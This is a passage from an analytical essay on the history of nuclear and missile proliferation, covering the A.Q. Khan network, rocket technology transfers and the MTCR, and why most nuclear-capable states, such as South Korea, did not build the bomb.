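Iran and Libya then received the same flawed design, along with used and broken parts. Khan himself said both countries lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Iran recognised that the centrifuge was poor but did not test one based on a new design until 2009. Libya made little progress, and may have wanted its programme partly as something to bargain away.

The network also exposed its customers, because they all used the same parts and intelligence agencies that learned to recognise these in one country could recognise them in another. The United States and Britain knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory and intercepted the ship, the BBC China. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that year. Detailed knowledge of the design later helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges, including with the Stuxnet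 computer virus.

This explains Libya well and Iran fairly well, but the argument about Pakistan is weaker. Comparing six years with two is unfair if the states that built their own machines had better engineers and stronger industries. Montgomery also says that Pakistan had trouble making parts at home, which could have delayed a simpler centrifuge too. Pakistan did get the bomb, so at most the stolen plans delayed it, and China then supplied much of what Pakistan could not easily develop.

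North Korea is the hardest case for Montgomery's argument, as he partly acknowledges. It chose a better centrifuge than Iran and Libya did, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. The size of the aluminium tubes it ordered gave it away, but Montgomery thinks other governments made poor use of this clue. He responds that the 2006 test used plutonium, so Khan's technology did not give North Korea its first bomb any sooner.

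North Korea's plutonium programme did not depend on a secret network. According to Braun and Chyba, analysts believe that the country modelled its reactors on a 1950s British type, using published technical literature. By American estimates, it had separated enough plutonium for at least two weapons before it agreed to freeze the work in 1994. The centrifuge deliveries reportedly began several years later.

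Montgomery is therefore probably right about North Korea's first test. But foreign help can affect more than a state's first weapon. The 1994 agreement had frozen plutonium production, and centrifuges offered another way to make fissile material, in buildings that are much harder to find. Montgomery accepts that centrifuges have enlarged North Korea's arsenal. Bad plans and a lack of tacit knowledge held back Libya and Iran, but they did not stop North Korea, which chose the better design, learned to make the parts itself and was determined to have more bombs.

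## How much rocket technology was handed over, and did refusal stop anyone?

Governments shared rocket technology more freely than nuclear technology. No state gave another a finished bomb, but several supplied finished missiles, and Russia supplied the whole first stage of South Korea's first satellite launcher. The table lists the main transfers. The American and Soviet entries are for technology seized from Germany as spoils of war.

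| Recipient | What it received | Before its first orbit? | What it still had to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | V-2 missiles and German engineers, from 1945 | Yes | Larger rockets and upper stages |
| Soviet Union | V-2 parts, factories and German engineers, from 1945 | Yes | The R-7, a far larger rocket of a new design |
| China | Soviet R-2 missiles, drawings and advisers, 1957–60 | Yes | Bigger engines and rockets with several stages |
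| Japan | American licences for a version of the Delta rocket, first flown in 1975 | No | All of its first launcher |
| India | French Viking engine technology, from the 1970s | Yes, but its first launcher did not use it | All of its first launcher |
| Iran | North Korean missiles and technology, from the 1990s | Yes | An upper stage and the guidance to reach orbit |
| South Korea | Complete Russian first stages, flown 2009–13 | Yes | The second stage, and later a first stage of its own |

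France and Israel had help too. German engineers worked on French rockets after the war, and the French company Dassault developed Israel's first ballistic missile. The claim that owners handed over little is therefore weaker for rockets than for the bomb.

### How far a foreign missile takes a state

The transferred missiles fell well short of orbital speed. A V-2 was moving at about 1.6 kilometres per second when its engine cut out, a fifth of the 7.8 that a low orbit requires. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram had only about 4 percent of what it would need in orbit. The R-2, an enlarged V-2, reached a little over 2 kilometres per second, and North Korea's Nodong reaches about 3. To reach orbit, a state that received one still had to build more stages and learn to steer them.

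China took almost ten years after the Soviet advisers left in 1960 to launch a satellite, and it based its launcher on a missile of its own design. Dryden, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *How and why does space power develop over time?*, note that Chinese space scientists had also trained in the United States, Germany, the Soviet Union and Britain. The best known, Qian Xuesen, had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The American government accused him of communist sympathies and deported him in 1955, and he then led China's missile programme.

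German expertise mattered more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2, also led the team that built the rocket for the first American satellite. The Soviet Union kept its German engineers apart from its own designers and had sent most of them home by 1953, four years before Sputnik.

Analysts generally trace the first stage of Iran's Safir launcher to North Korea's Nodong missile. North Korea also supplied the missile programmes of Libya and Pakistan, as Braun and Chyba describe, but neither country has reached orbit on its own rocket. A foreign missile saved a state some of the work of building a launcher, but most of the work remained.

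Japan and India each developed the ability to launch satellites themselves, and foreign technology improved it. Japan's first launcher was its own. The American licences then gave Japan a bigger rocket sooner, but they restricted whose satellites it could launch, and Japan was not free of them until the all-Japanese H-II in 1994. Indian engineers learned to make the Viking engine by working with its French manufacturer. Their version powers a stage of the PSLV, which first reached orbit in 1994, 14 years after India's first satellite launch.

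South Korea bought the most complete hardware but probably learned the least from it. Russia delivered finished first stages but did not teach South Korea to make them. The first two launches failed, and the third reached orbit in 2013. South Korea took another nine years to reach orbit with a rocket it had built entirely itself.

### What the MTCR asks of its members

The MTCR, the 1987 agreement on missile exports, was meant to restrict this trade. None of its 35 members can veto another's exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The MTCR has no inspectors and no formal way to enforce compliance. It does not stop members from building their own rockets, and it places no obligations on states outside it.

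The guidelines divide exports into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with their stages, engines and guidance systems. The *MTCR Handbook* describes a "strong presumption of denial" for these, so a government should refuse to export them unless it has an exceptional reason. The only absolute ban is on exporting the factories that make them. Category II includes smaller rockets with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and a long list of materials and equipment, most of which have other uses. Members have more freedom to sell these, but should consider what the buyer wants them for and whether its stated purpose is credible.

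Large satellite launchers are in Category I too, despite the guidelines' assurance about national space programmes. According to the Missile Technology Control Regime's website, launcher technology is "virtually identical" to that of ballistic missiles. Members can decide for themselves how to resolve this tension.

In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Vann Van Diepen, a former American non-proliferation official, describes the strict policy that the United States followed from 1993 to 2025. It would not support space launchers in countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), or encourage new ones in member countries. In general, it exported only to the European and Japanese programmes, which it had supported before 1987.

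### Who was stopped, delayed or provoked

Refusals and pressure had very different results:

| State | Refusal or pressure | Effect on its launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | American pressure to end the Condor II missile | Stopped, though a new launcher is now in development |
| South Africa | American pressure and sanctions | Stopped |
| Taiwan | American pressure against long-range missiles | Stopped so far |
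| India | Russia's withdrawal from a sale of engine technology, under American pressure | Delayed a more powerful launcher |
| South Korea | American limits on its missiles, and refusal to share launch technology | Probably delayed, and turned towards Russia |
| France, West Germany and their partners | American conditions on launching communications satellites | Provoked, in part: Ariane |

### Symphonie and the decision to build Ariane

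In the 1960s the United States wanted one worldwide system of communications satellites, run by an international organisation called Intelsat. Under the first agreements, the United States held about 60 percent of Intelsat's votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). A presidential directive of 1965 restricted American help for foreign satellites that might compete with Intelsat.

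In 1968, France and West Germany asked NASA to launch two communications satellites they were building, called Symphonie. NASA agreed to launch them for a fee if they were experimental. Symphonie's managers concluded that the United States would refuse to launch a commercial successor.

ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, the manufacturer's account, calls this the impetus for the European rocket. In Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, Hubert Curien, who later headed the European Space Agency, says only that Symphonie helped bring about the decision.

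The dates support Curien's version. European governments had been negotiating over a joint launcher since 1960, eight years before the request to NASA. In October 1972 the White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* promised launches to all countries on a "non-discriminatory, reimbursable basis", but European ministers still approved Ariane the following July. Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie* says the final terms for Symphonie allowed only experimental and humanitarian use. Those terms date from June 1974, eleven months after ministers approved Ariane, so they cannot have caused that decision.

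Uncertainty about future launches is a better explanation than a single refusal. In 1970 Washington said it would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against the launch, which Europeans understood to require a two-thirds majority. A few months later it said that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. This roughly doubled the share of votes Europe needed, which had been just over a third. Washington's 1972 promise still depended on international arrangements of this kind, so a European company planning a satellite could not be sure of getting it launched.

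European governments were willing to pay more to avoid this risk. Late in 1971 their joint space research organisation agreed to prefer European launchers as long as they cost at most 25 percent more than foreign ones. This limit would not apply if the United States refused a launch.

Europe also had other reasons to want its own launcher. A CIA report, *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*, named Europe's wish to improve its position in aerospace technology as a primary motive for the satellites. France wanted independence from the United States in most things at the time, and would probably have pushed for a launcher without the dispute. But the dispute made it easier for France to persuade its partners to pay.

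American policy had failed to protect the American lead. In March 1984 Ariane launched a satellite for Intelsat itself, its sixth success in eight flights, according to NZPA-AP's *Shuttle ‘unfair’ to Europeans*. Ariane later won most of the commercial launch market. The episode did not add a state to the list, because France was already on it.

### India's cryogenic engine

India wanted a cryogenic upper stage, which burns very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, to lift heavy communications satellites. In January 1991 its space agency, ISRO, ordered engines and the technology to make them from Glavkosmos, the Soviet space export agency. The contract was worth 2.35 billion rupees, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. The United States objected that the sale broke MTCR rules, and in May 1992 it imposed sanctions on ISRO. Russia, which had inherited the contract, suspended it in October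 1993, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). It then agreed to sell seven finished engines without the technology to make them.

The military case for blocking the sale was weak, because these propellants are poorly suited to missiles. Thakur (2014) mentions reports that the United States also had commercial motives. But the MTCR list covers rocket engines of this size regardless of propellant, so the United States could object under the rules without showing that India would use the engine in a missile.

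India started developing its own version of the engine in 1994. The first successful flight was on 5 January 2014, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India (2014). ISRO's scientists blamed the 20 years on the denial of the technology, but learning to make the engine with Russian help would also have taken time. If that had taken ten years from the 1991 contract, India would have had its engine about thirteen years sooner.

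Even those thirteen years would not all be due to the refusal. In 1994 police arrested Nambi Narayanan, a leading engineer on the project, on spying charges that the courts later threw out. Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project* calls the affair a major setback. According to another article in Frontline, the French maker of the Viking had earlier offered ISRO its cryogenic engine technology for 10 million rupees, a thousandth of what it asked a decade later. ISRO declined because it wanted its staff to concentrate on the PSLV.

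The refusal was also incomplete. Some Russian drawings had already arrived, and India modelled its engine entirely on the Russian one, according to Frontline's *Russian route*. Russia also sold India seven engines, which let it start flying its new launcher in 2001. For more than a decade India could use a cryogenic engine but not make a working one, although it had been able to reach orbit since 1980.

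### The launchers that were abandoned

Argentina's air force developed the Condor II in the 1980s with Egyptian and Iraqi partners and European suppliers. The missile was designed to carry about 500 kilograms over about 1,000 kilometres, well above the MTCR threshold, and could have become the basis of a satellite launcher. The United States pressed the suppliers to withdraw and Argentina to stop. President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989 during a severe economic crisis, wanted good relations with Washington and agreed. Argentina scrapped the project and joined the MTCR in 1993. American rockets then launched its scientific satellites.

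South Africa had developed its RSA-3 rocket with Israeli help, and it closely resembled Israel's Shavit. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on the South African state arms company over this missile trade. By then South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, so it no longer had a warhead for a long-range missile to carry. The rocket would have had to pay for itself through commercial launches, which was unlikely. The government cancelled it in 1994 and joined the MTCR in 1995.

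Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and for help against China, so it has strong reason to heed American objections. It ended a ballistic missile project in the early 1980s under American pressure and did not try to build a launcher from it. It later bought launches, starting with one on an American rocket in 1999.

In all three cases, outside pressure came when the government had less reason to continue or strongly needed American goodwill. Export controls may have made the projects slower and more expensive, but these cases don't show that a lack of parts alone can end a programme. Neither do the other abandoned launchers. Iraq's programme ended with the Gulf War of 1991 and the disarmament that followed. Brazil had trouble importing components, but its rocket also failed repeatedly.

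### South Korea's missile limits

In 1979 South Korea agreed, in return for American missile technology, not to build missiles that flew further than 180 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead. The United States let it raise the range to 300 kilometres in 2001 and 800 in 2012, and removed the limit on warhead weight in 2017. The remaining limits ended in May 2021.

The agreement also restricted large solid-fuel rockets for space launch until 2020. This closed off the route that Japan, India and Israel had taken to their first satellites. South Korea had to learn to build large liquid-fuel engines instead, and the United States would not help. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025) argues that American policy encouraged South Korea and other allies to rely on Russian suppliers.

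South Korea reached orbit on its own Nuri rocket in June 2022, 13 months after the limits on its missiles ended. The timing is mostly coincidence, since Nuri uses liquid fuel and engineers had been working on it for more than a decade. The limits lasted over 40 years because South Korea depended on American protection. South Korea still built a launcher, and it turned to Russia for help because of the limits.

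### How well has the MTCR worked?

Supporters of the MTCR argue that it helped limit the spread of missiles. Karp writes in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* that more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry in the late 1970s, and thinks the MTCR became a major force against it. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* says that the spread of missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction has been suppressed "to a remarkable degree", but acknowledges Iran and North Korea as grave challenges. Iran's Khorramshahr missile probably derives from a North Korean one with Soviet origins.

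The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry is more skeptical, concluding in *Beyond the MTCR* (2003) that the MTCR and a code of conduct agreed in 2002 may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but cannot prevent it from eventually succeeding. He proposes adding bans on flight tests, regional missile-free zones, verification, and offers of space services.

The launch record partly supports him. Seven states had reached orbit when the MTCR began in April 1987, and seven have done so since. Of the later seven, Italy, South Korea, New Zealand and Germany were members, and the MTCR does not restrict members' own rockets. Israel, Iran and North Korea were outside it. Israel reached orbit only 17 months after the MTCR began, too soon for export controls to have made much difference. But Iran and North Korea both reached orbit despite being the kind of state the controls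 were meant to stop.

The MTCR may explain part of the twenty-year gap between Israel's first launch and Iran's, though the Cold War also ended in those years and several governments lost interest in missiles. Mistry's word "temporarily" may be too pessimistic, because a delay can be as good as a permanent stop if it outlasts the government that wanted the weapon. Argentina gave up the Condor more than thirty years ago and has not built a comparable missile.

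In January 2025 the United States relaxed its own policy, allowing itself to support launchers in selected countries with strong export controls, including some outside the MTCR. Wilson and Swope welcomed the change, arguing that other suppliers had never adopted the strict American reading and that the United States was losing partners without preventing much. Van Diepen objected that Washington could no longer insist that launchers and missiles were interchangeable, which had been its main argument against Iran's and North Korea's space programmes. Other suppliers could also claim the same discretion to help their own friends.

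Both arguments have merit, and the choice between them depends on whether allies or adversaries are the greater concern. American policy has kept moving towards allowing more sales. A policy of 20 August 2026 required officials to update export controls within 120 days so that American companies could sell more launch technology to allies, according to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*. Private companies also make exports harder to control. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) found that some of the newer space companies knew too little about export controls and might be vulnerable to buyers who hid their purpose.

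### Buying a launch instead

Most countries never had to ask for rocket technology, because they could buy launches. Britain, the clearest example, gave up its Black Arrow rocket because American launches would be cheaper. British ministers had argued since 1966 that Europe should rely on American rockets, while France wanted independence. The two governments mainly disagreed about how far to trust the United States as a supplier.

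Buying launches also suited rich countries with close allies. Dryden and colleagues cite Canada and Australia, which let wealthier countries solve the technical problems and then shared in the results. An offer of launches can therefore work as demand-side control, which is the purpose of the space services Mistry proposed. But the offer has to be dependable. Europe's experience with Symphonie suggests that a seller who attaches changing conditions gives customers a reason to become competitors.

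Being able to buy satellite launches does little to dissuade a state that wants missiles. Iran's first satellite went up on a Russian rocket in 2005, and Iran launched its own rocket less than four years later. In the 1960s, American officials offered to help with Europe's civilian launcher, partly in the hope that France would have less money and fewer engineers for its nuclear missiles, but France built the missiles anyway.

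### Prestige

Buying a launch also doesn't bring the prestige of having one's own rocket. In *The Power of the Space Club* (2017), the political scientist Deganit Paikowsky argues that states see the countries with their own space capabilities as a club and want to join it for the status. Barnhart's account of the Space Race as a contest for prestige implies that the United States and the Soviet Union had the same motive.

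The timing of some launches fits this well, because a missile programme did not need launches near national anniversaries. Iran first reached orbit during celebrations of the thirtieth anniversary of its revolution. North Korea invited foreign journalists to watch an attempt on 13 April 2012, two days before the centenary of its founder's birth, but the rocket failed.

Prestige is still hard to separate from other motives. Iran and North Korea also wanted missiles, and France wanted an aerospace industry. Canada and Australia could have afforded the status of a launching state but chose not to pay for it. Dryden and colleagues found that income per person and the size of the armed forces predicted whether a country had any satellites, but their analysis did not measure prestige and counted satellites rather than launchers. Prestige probably has more effect on when a government launches and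 how long it keeps paying after failures than on whether it starts a launch program.

A refusal can make eventual success more prestigious. When India's cryogenic engine finally worked, the government told parliament that India was the sixth nation to prove the technology. At mission control, ISRO's leaders recalled that other countries had denied them the technology.

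## Why did most states able to build the bomb not build it?

Thirty-one countries developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, and only ten of them built any. This count comes from *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015), which treats a country as capable once it has a working plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 capable states. Both lists differ from Bleek's list of 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme.

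The number of states that held back depends on the test of capability:

| Test of being able to build the bomb | States that pass | Of these, never built it |
|---|---|---|
| Has built a research reactor | 69 | 59 |
| Has had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant (Fuhrmann and Tkach) | 31 | 21 |
| Can make nuclear fuel in large plants (Nelson and Sprecher, states without nuclear weapons only) | 5 | 5 |

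Having a research reactor is too loose a test of whether a state could build the bomb, since Jamaica passes it. The strictest test leaves only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, and it would have missed South Africa, which made its bombs with a smaller plant than the test requires. The middle test is the best of the three, although it counts Yugoslavia, which could separate only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory. By that test, roughly twenty states got some or most of the way to a bomb and stopped.

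Some states may have stopped at latency, the ability to build a bomb, because it was useful in itself. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to be the targets of military disputes. If latency was the reason, a state can get part of the protection of a bomb without paying for one or breaking a treaty. But many latent states were also rich and had powerful allies, which could have kept them out of disputes.

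### The suppliers organise

India's 1974 test relied on a Canadian reactor, and the embarrassment persuaded nuclear exporters to coordinate. They agreed on a "trigger list" of items to export only under safeguards, as Asterisk recounts. They then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, originally called the London Club, which set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. France was reluctant at first, and the exporters had no common rules for safeguards on sensitive plants until the autumn of 1975, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr 2017).

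The best evidence that these controls worked is that the number of states with enrichment or reprocessing plants stopped growing in the early 1970s and has stayed roughly constant since, peaking at 22 in 1987. But the number began to level off before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed, so the group can at most have helped to keep it down.

Export controls also cannot explain why a state that already has a plant does not use it for weapons. Japan and the Netherlands have had such plants for decades. Controls can keep a state from becoming capable, or delay it, but most of the 21 states in the table became capable anyway.

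### Protection, and the threat to withdraw it

Many American allies explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, even though a promise of protection from a nuclear-armed ally should make a state less interested in having its own bomb. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a count of 12 among the 27 states under American protection. The 12 included Britain, France, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which hosted large numbers of American troops as well as American nuclear weapons.

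That is 44 percent of the protected states, compared with about 16 percent of all countries on Bleek's count. The United States mostly protected states that faced dangerous enemies, so the higher rate does not show that guarantees encouraged proliferation. But a guarantee alone often failed to remove interest in the bomb. Panda describes Charles de Gaulle asking President Kennedy in 1961 whether America would be ready to "trade New York for Paris". No answer could have settled the matter, and France had already tested a bomb by then.

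Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that the protector may also have to threaten to withdraw its protection. His case is West Germany from 1954 to 1969, which Jo and Gartzke's list of 21 programmes omits. On his account, West Germany wanted nuclear weapons in case the United States abandoned it. It gave up the idea because the United States threatened to stop protecting it and promised to continue if it complied. The threat works only on an ally that depends heavily on its protector's forces.

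Miller finds this convincing but asks how much reassurance is enough. West Germany had hundreds of thousands of American troops, a formal treaty, and physical access to American nuclear weapons under NATO arrangements. It still became interested in the bomb again when President Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for allies to share control of some nuclear weapons.

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, has a more basic objection. If a state wants the bomb because it fears abandonment, threatening to abandon it should make it want the bomb more. He thinks guarantees backed by troops on the ground are good at preventing interest in nuclear weapons but poor at ending it, and that economic and technological pressure works better once an ally has started pursuing them. The two views are compatible if the ally believes it can make its protection more secure by giving up the bomb.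 It is hard to establish from the documents whether an ally believed this.

Taiwan gives some support to both. It was among the states most dependent on American protection, yet the United States had to intervene twice to curb its nuclear work. American pressure stopped its reprocessing work in 1976, but Taiwan later resumed suspicious activity. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, one of Taiwan's senior nuclear scientists, defected to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved.

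In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that these episodes were parts of a single policy, in which the United States spent seventy years using treaties, guarantees, sanctions and even preventive military action to slow the spread of the bomb among friends and enemies alike. Lanoszka doubts that the policy was so consistent. The Ford administration, for example, could have pressed Japan harder for clear promises but chose not to. Washington had the tools Gavin describes, but it used them most firmly when this also served its other interests.

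The Soviet Union seems to have had less trouble with its allies over nuclear weapons than the United States did. By Lanoszka's count, five of 14 NATO allies had at least considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact. The Soviet Union could control the governments of Eastern Europe in ways that the United States could not control France.

### Sanctions that nobody sees

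Sanctions have a poor record against states already building a bomb. Horschig notes in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* that dozens of UN resolutions failed to stop North Korea and Iran. Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this record is misleading, because the threat of sanctions works mainly on states that never start a weapons program.

Miller argues that a government that depends on American trade, loans or aid will not begin a weapons programme if it expects to lose them by doing so. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that have little to lose or do not expect to be punished. Sanctions therefore fall on the states least likely to give in, and the threat's successes are hard to see because the states it deters are never sanctioned. Miller thinks other states had little reason to believe the United States would enforce its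 threats until the 1970s, when it stopped South Korea and Taiwan. This would explain why West Germany was not deterred earlier.

Lanoszka objects that other governments may not have noticed, because Washington handled both cases quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. His own book weakens this objection. He reports that in a public speech in October 1976, President Ford named South Korea and Taiwan as places where the United States had forced the cancellation of reprocessing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Congress passed in 1978, was also public.

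Miller's claim is plausible and fits the fall in new programmes since 1970, but it is hard to test because a state deterred by sanctions looks the same as one that never wanted the bomb. Researchers can compare dependent and independent states, but dependent states also tend to be American allies, which have other reasons not to build the bomb.

### Does the treaty restrain anyone?

Almost every state has joined the NPT, and very few members have built a bomb. This could mean that the treaty works, or that states that did not want the bomb were happy to promise not to build one. The second explanation was probably the more important one in the treaty's early years. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out at first, and all six had weapons programmes according to Jo and Gartzke's dates.

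However, some states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were still interested in the bomb. Iraq and Libya pursued it as members. South Korea had opposed ratification, and ratified partly because Canada made it a condition for selling a reactor. If the treaty had only recorded what its members already intended, South Korea would not have needed such pressure, and Iraq and Libya would not have cheated.

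The treaty could restrain its members in two ways. A member that wants a bomb has to either deceive inspectors or withdraw openly and face the consequences. The treaty also lets neighbours reassure one another. Two rivals might each prefer that neither had the bomb, yet both start programmes for fear of coming second. Regional agreements such as the Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed, help with the same problem. Argentina and Brazil, which had both built enrichment plants, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear material.

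The NPT also depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the two colluded to keep the bomb from others, much as firms in a cartel cooperate to keep out competitors. The timing supports this argument, since serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, the year after China's test. Both superpowers also pressured their own allies. On this view, the treaty mattered largely because the two strongest states wanted it to, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of their pressure.

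Many writers also credit a norm, a shared belief that respectable states do not acquire nuclear weapons. Hymans observes that the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea did not break it, and that by 2013 fewer states than ever engaged in suspicious nuclear activity. He thinks the bomb is too destructive for most military purposes, so it appeals only to a few leaders whom he calls paranoid and power-mad. This is too strong, because Britain and France had ordinary reasons of security and prestige for building the bomb, and many governments that gave it up still wanted an ally to threaten its use on their behalf.

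### Governments that did not want it, and governments that could not manage it

In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), the political scientist Etel Solingen attributes the choice to domestic politics. She argues that leaders who stay in power by delivering exports, foreign investment and growth avoid the bomb because it would frighten customers and lenders. Leaders who rely on closed economies and nationalism have less to lose from pursuing it. This matches the broad contrast between East Asia, where Japan, South Korea and Taiwan became rich without the bomb, and the Middle East, where Iraq and Libya pursued it.

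The theory is weaker on timing, because South Korea was already committed to export-led growth when it began its nuclear weapons programme. Solingen cites a remark by South Korea's president about ending wasteful activities, but Lanoszka adds that the remark does not mention nuclear weapons and could refer to almost anything. An open economy does seem to make a state more vulnerable to pressure, which is a more modest claim and fits the evidence better.

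Other governments wanted the bomb and failed to build it. Hymans blames the high failure rate of later projects on rulers who interfered in them. He describes how Iraq, after invading Kuwait in 1990, began a crash programme to make one bomb from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied for its reactors. The programme made almost no progress. During the war that followed the invasion, the regime kept its leading nuclear workers inside their plants as human shields.

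*Unclear Physics* (2016), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, also compares Iraq and Libya, using interviews and documents from both programmes. She puts more weight on state capacity, meaning whether a government's institutions can plan, carry out and oversee a complex project. She judges that Iraq almost succeeded despite its problems, whereas Libya, which had weaker institutions, never came close. Hymans thinks Iraq was nowhere near a bomb, so the two disagree about how much the 1991 war delayed one. They agree that money and equipment were not enough. Incompetence cannot explain why countries like Japan, Canada and West Germany did not build the bomb, because their engineers would have had little trouble doing so.

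### Bombing the plant

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor France was building for Iraq. The raid set back any plan to take plutonium from it, but also gave Iraq a reason to work in secret. According to Hymans, the reactor had not been a serious weapons threat, and the attack made Iraqi scientists enthusiastic about a bomb project, which they then hid from inspectors. The project ended because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

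Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor in Syria looks more successful. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult. Two cases with such different outcomes are too few to tell whether air strikes usually work, and the effect of the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 is still disputed.

The states that get attacked are also not typical. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found that governments are most likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, when they feel most threatened by the country that runs it. An especially hostile state may also be more determined to build the bomb, so a failure to stop its programme is weak evidence of how other states would respond. The possibility of an attack may deter some weak states from trying,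 but it does not explain why Sweden or Australia gave up, since nobody was going to bomb them.

### South Korea: several causes at once

South Korea is a good case of how these causes combine, because most of them were present there and the American records are unusually full. In 1970 it was an American ally that hosted more than 60,000 American troops and a stock of American nuclear weapons. North Korea was militarily stronger and in January 1968 had sent commandos to kill the South's president, Park Chung-hee.

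Park apparently sought a bomb because of an American decision, not because of that attack. In August 1969 President Nixon assured him that the United States would not reduce its commitments. Within months Nixon decided to withdraw a division of about 20,000 men from South Korea. Park had believed that sending some 50,000 troops to the war in Vietnam would prevent this. In August 1970 Vice President Agnew made matters worse by saying that all American troops would leave South Korea within five years.

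That same month South Korea had a new defence research agency and a weapons committee, which later directed nuclear work. Lanoszka dates the weapons programme, known as Project 890, from 1972. According to a CIA report summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park authorised it in late 1974. Researchers have found no South Korean record of why he did so, and his papers may not survive. The case for blaming the troop withdrawal rests on its timing, later interviews with officials, and the fact that the nuclear weapons stayed while the troops left.

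South Korea lacked plutonium for its programme, so it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from the French company Saint-Gobain and reactors from Canada. In October 1975 the South Korean ambassador told American officials that the plant was too small for weapons. They replied that a year of uninterrupted running could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador admitted that this was a "devastating" point.

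American officials had received a warning the previous November that Park wanted a bomb by 1977. They feared the effect on the whole region. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum from Lodal and Elliott to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, predicted that North Korea would ask its allies for the same capability. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised Washington to be "direct, early, and firm".

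The pressure came from several directions:

- **The treaty.** South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, largely because of Canada's condition for the reactor sale. Washington still did not trust it. A State Department document said that reprocessing would raise "the most serious questions" about its intentions despite ratification.
- **Money.** Washington linked the French plant to $249 million in credits for Kori-2, South Korea's second nuclear power reactor. A congressional committee chairman had also warned that the credits were in trouble if the plant went ahead, which made the threat more believable. South Korea imported more than half its energy and badly wanted nuclear power.
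- **Supply.** France raised no objection to cancellation. Its representative told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing and that Saint-Gobain would only need compensation. The State Department was careful not to give the impression that it was trying to take French business.
- **Reassurance.** Ford promised Park that the troops would stay, and Kissinger blocked Pentagon plans to restructure them.

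South Korea refused at first, pointing out that Japan was doing the same thing, but gave up the French plant in January 1976. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008) describes South Korean foreign ministry papers that also attribute the decision to American opposition. According to the CIA, Park suspended the whole weapons programme in December 1976.

Lanoszka found no American document that clearly shows the United States threatening to abandon South Korea altogether, though several accounts say it did. The nearest thing to contemporary evidence is a British ambassador's note of a conversation with Sneider, according to which Sneider had orders to warn Park that the United States would end economic aid and withdraw its nuclear weapons. In May 1976 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, reportedly warned that Washington might review the whole relationship. South Korea had cancelled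 the plant four months earlier, so this warning cannot explain the cancellation, though it may have helped end the rest of the programme.

The settlement nearly collapsed. Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election after promising to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. That November Park told an adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully but "without making much noise". Carter wanted to warn Park that any move towards a bomb would end the security relationship, even though he was already removing the troops. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal. South Korean scientists still carried out secret experiments with plutonium and enriched uranium in the 1980s, after Park's death.

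South Korea started its nuclear weapons programme because it doubted that the United States would protect it, and stopped mainly because of economic pressure combined with renewed American protection. Supply controls also helped because the programme was at an early stage. South Korea had no reprocessing plant, so Washington only had to persuade a few friendly governments not to supply one.

### Was withholding the plant enough?

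While France was negotiating to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, it was also negotiating to sell one to Pakistan. France withdrew from that deal too under American pressure, in 1978, but Pakistan built the bomb by enriching uranium instead.

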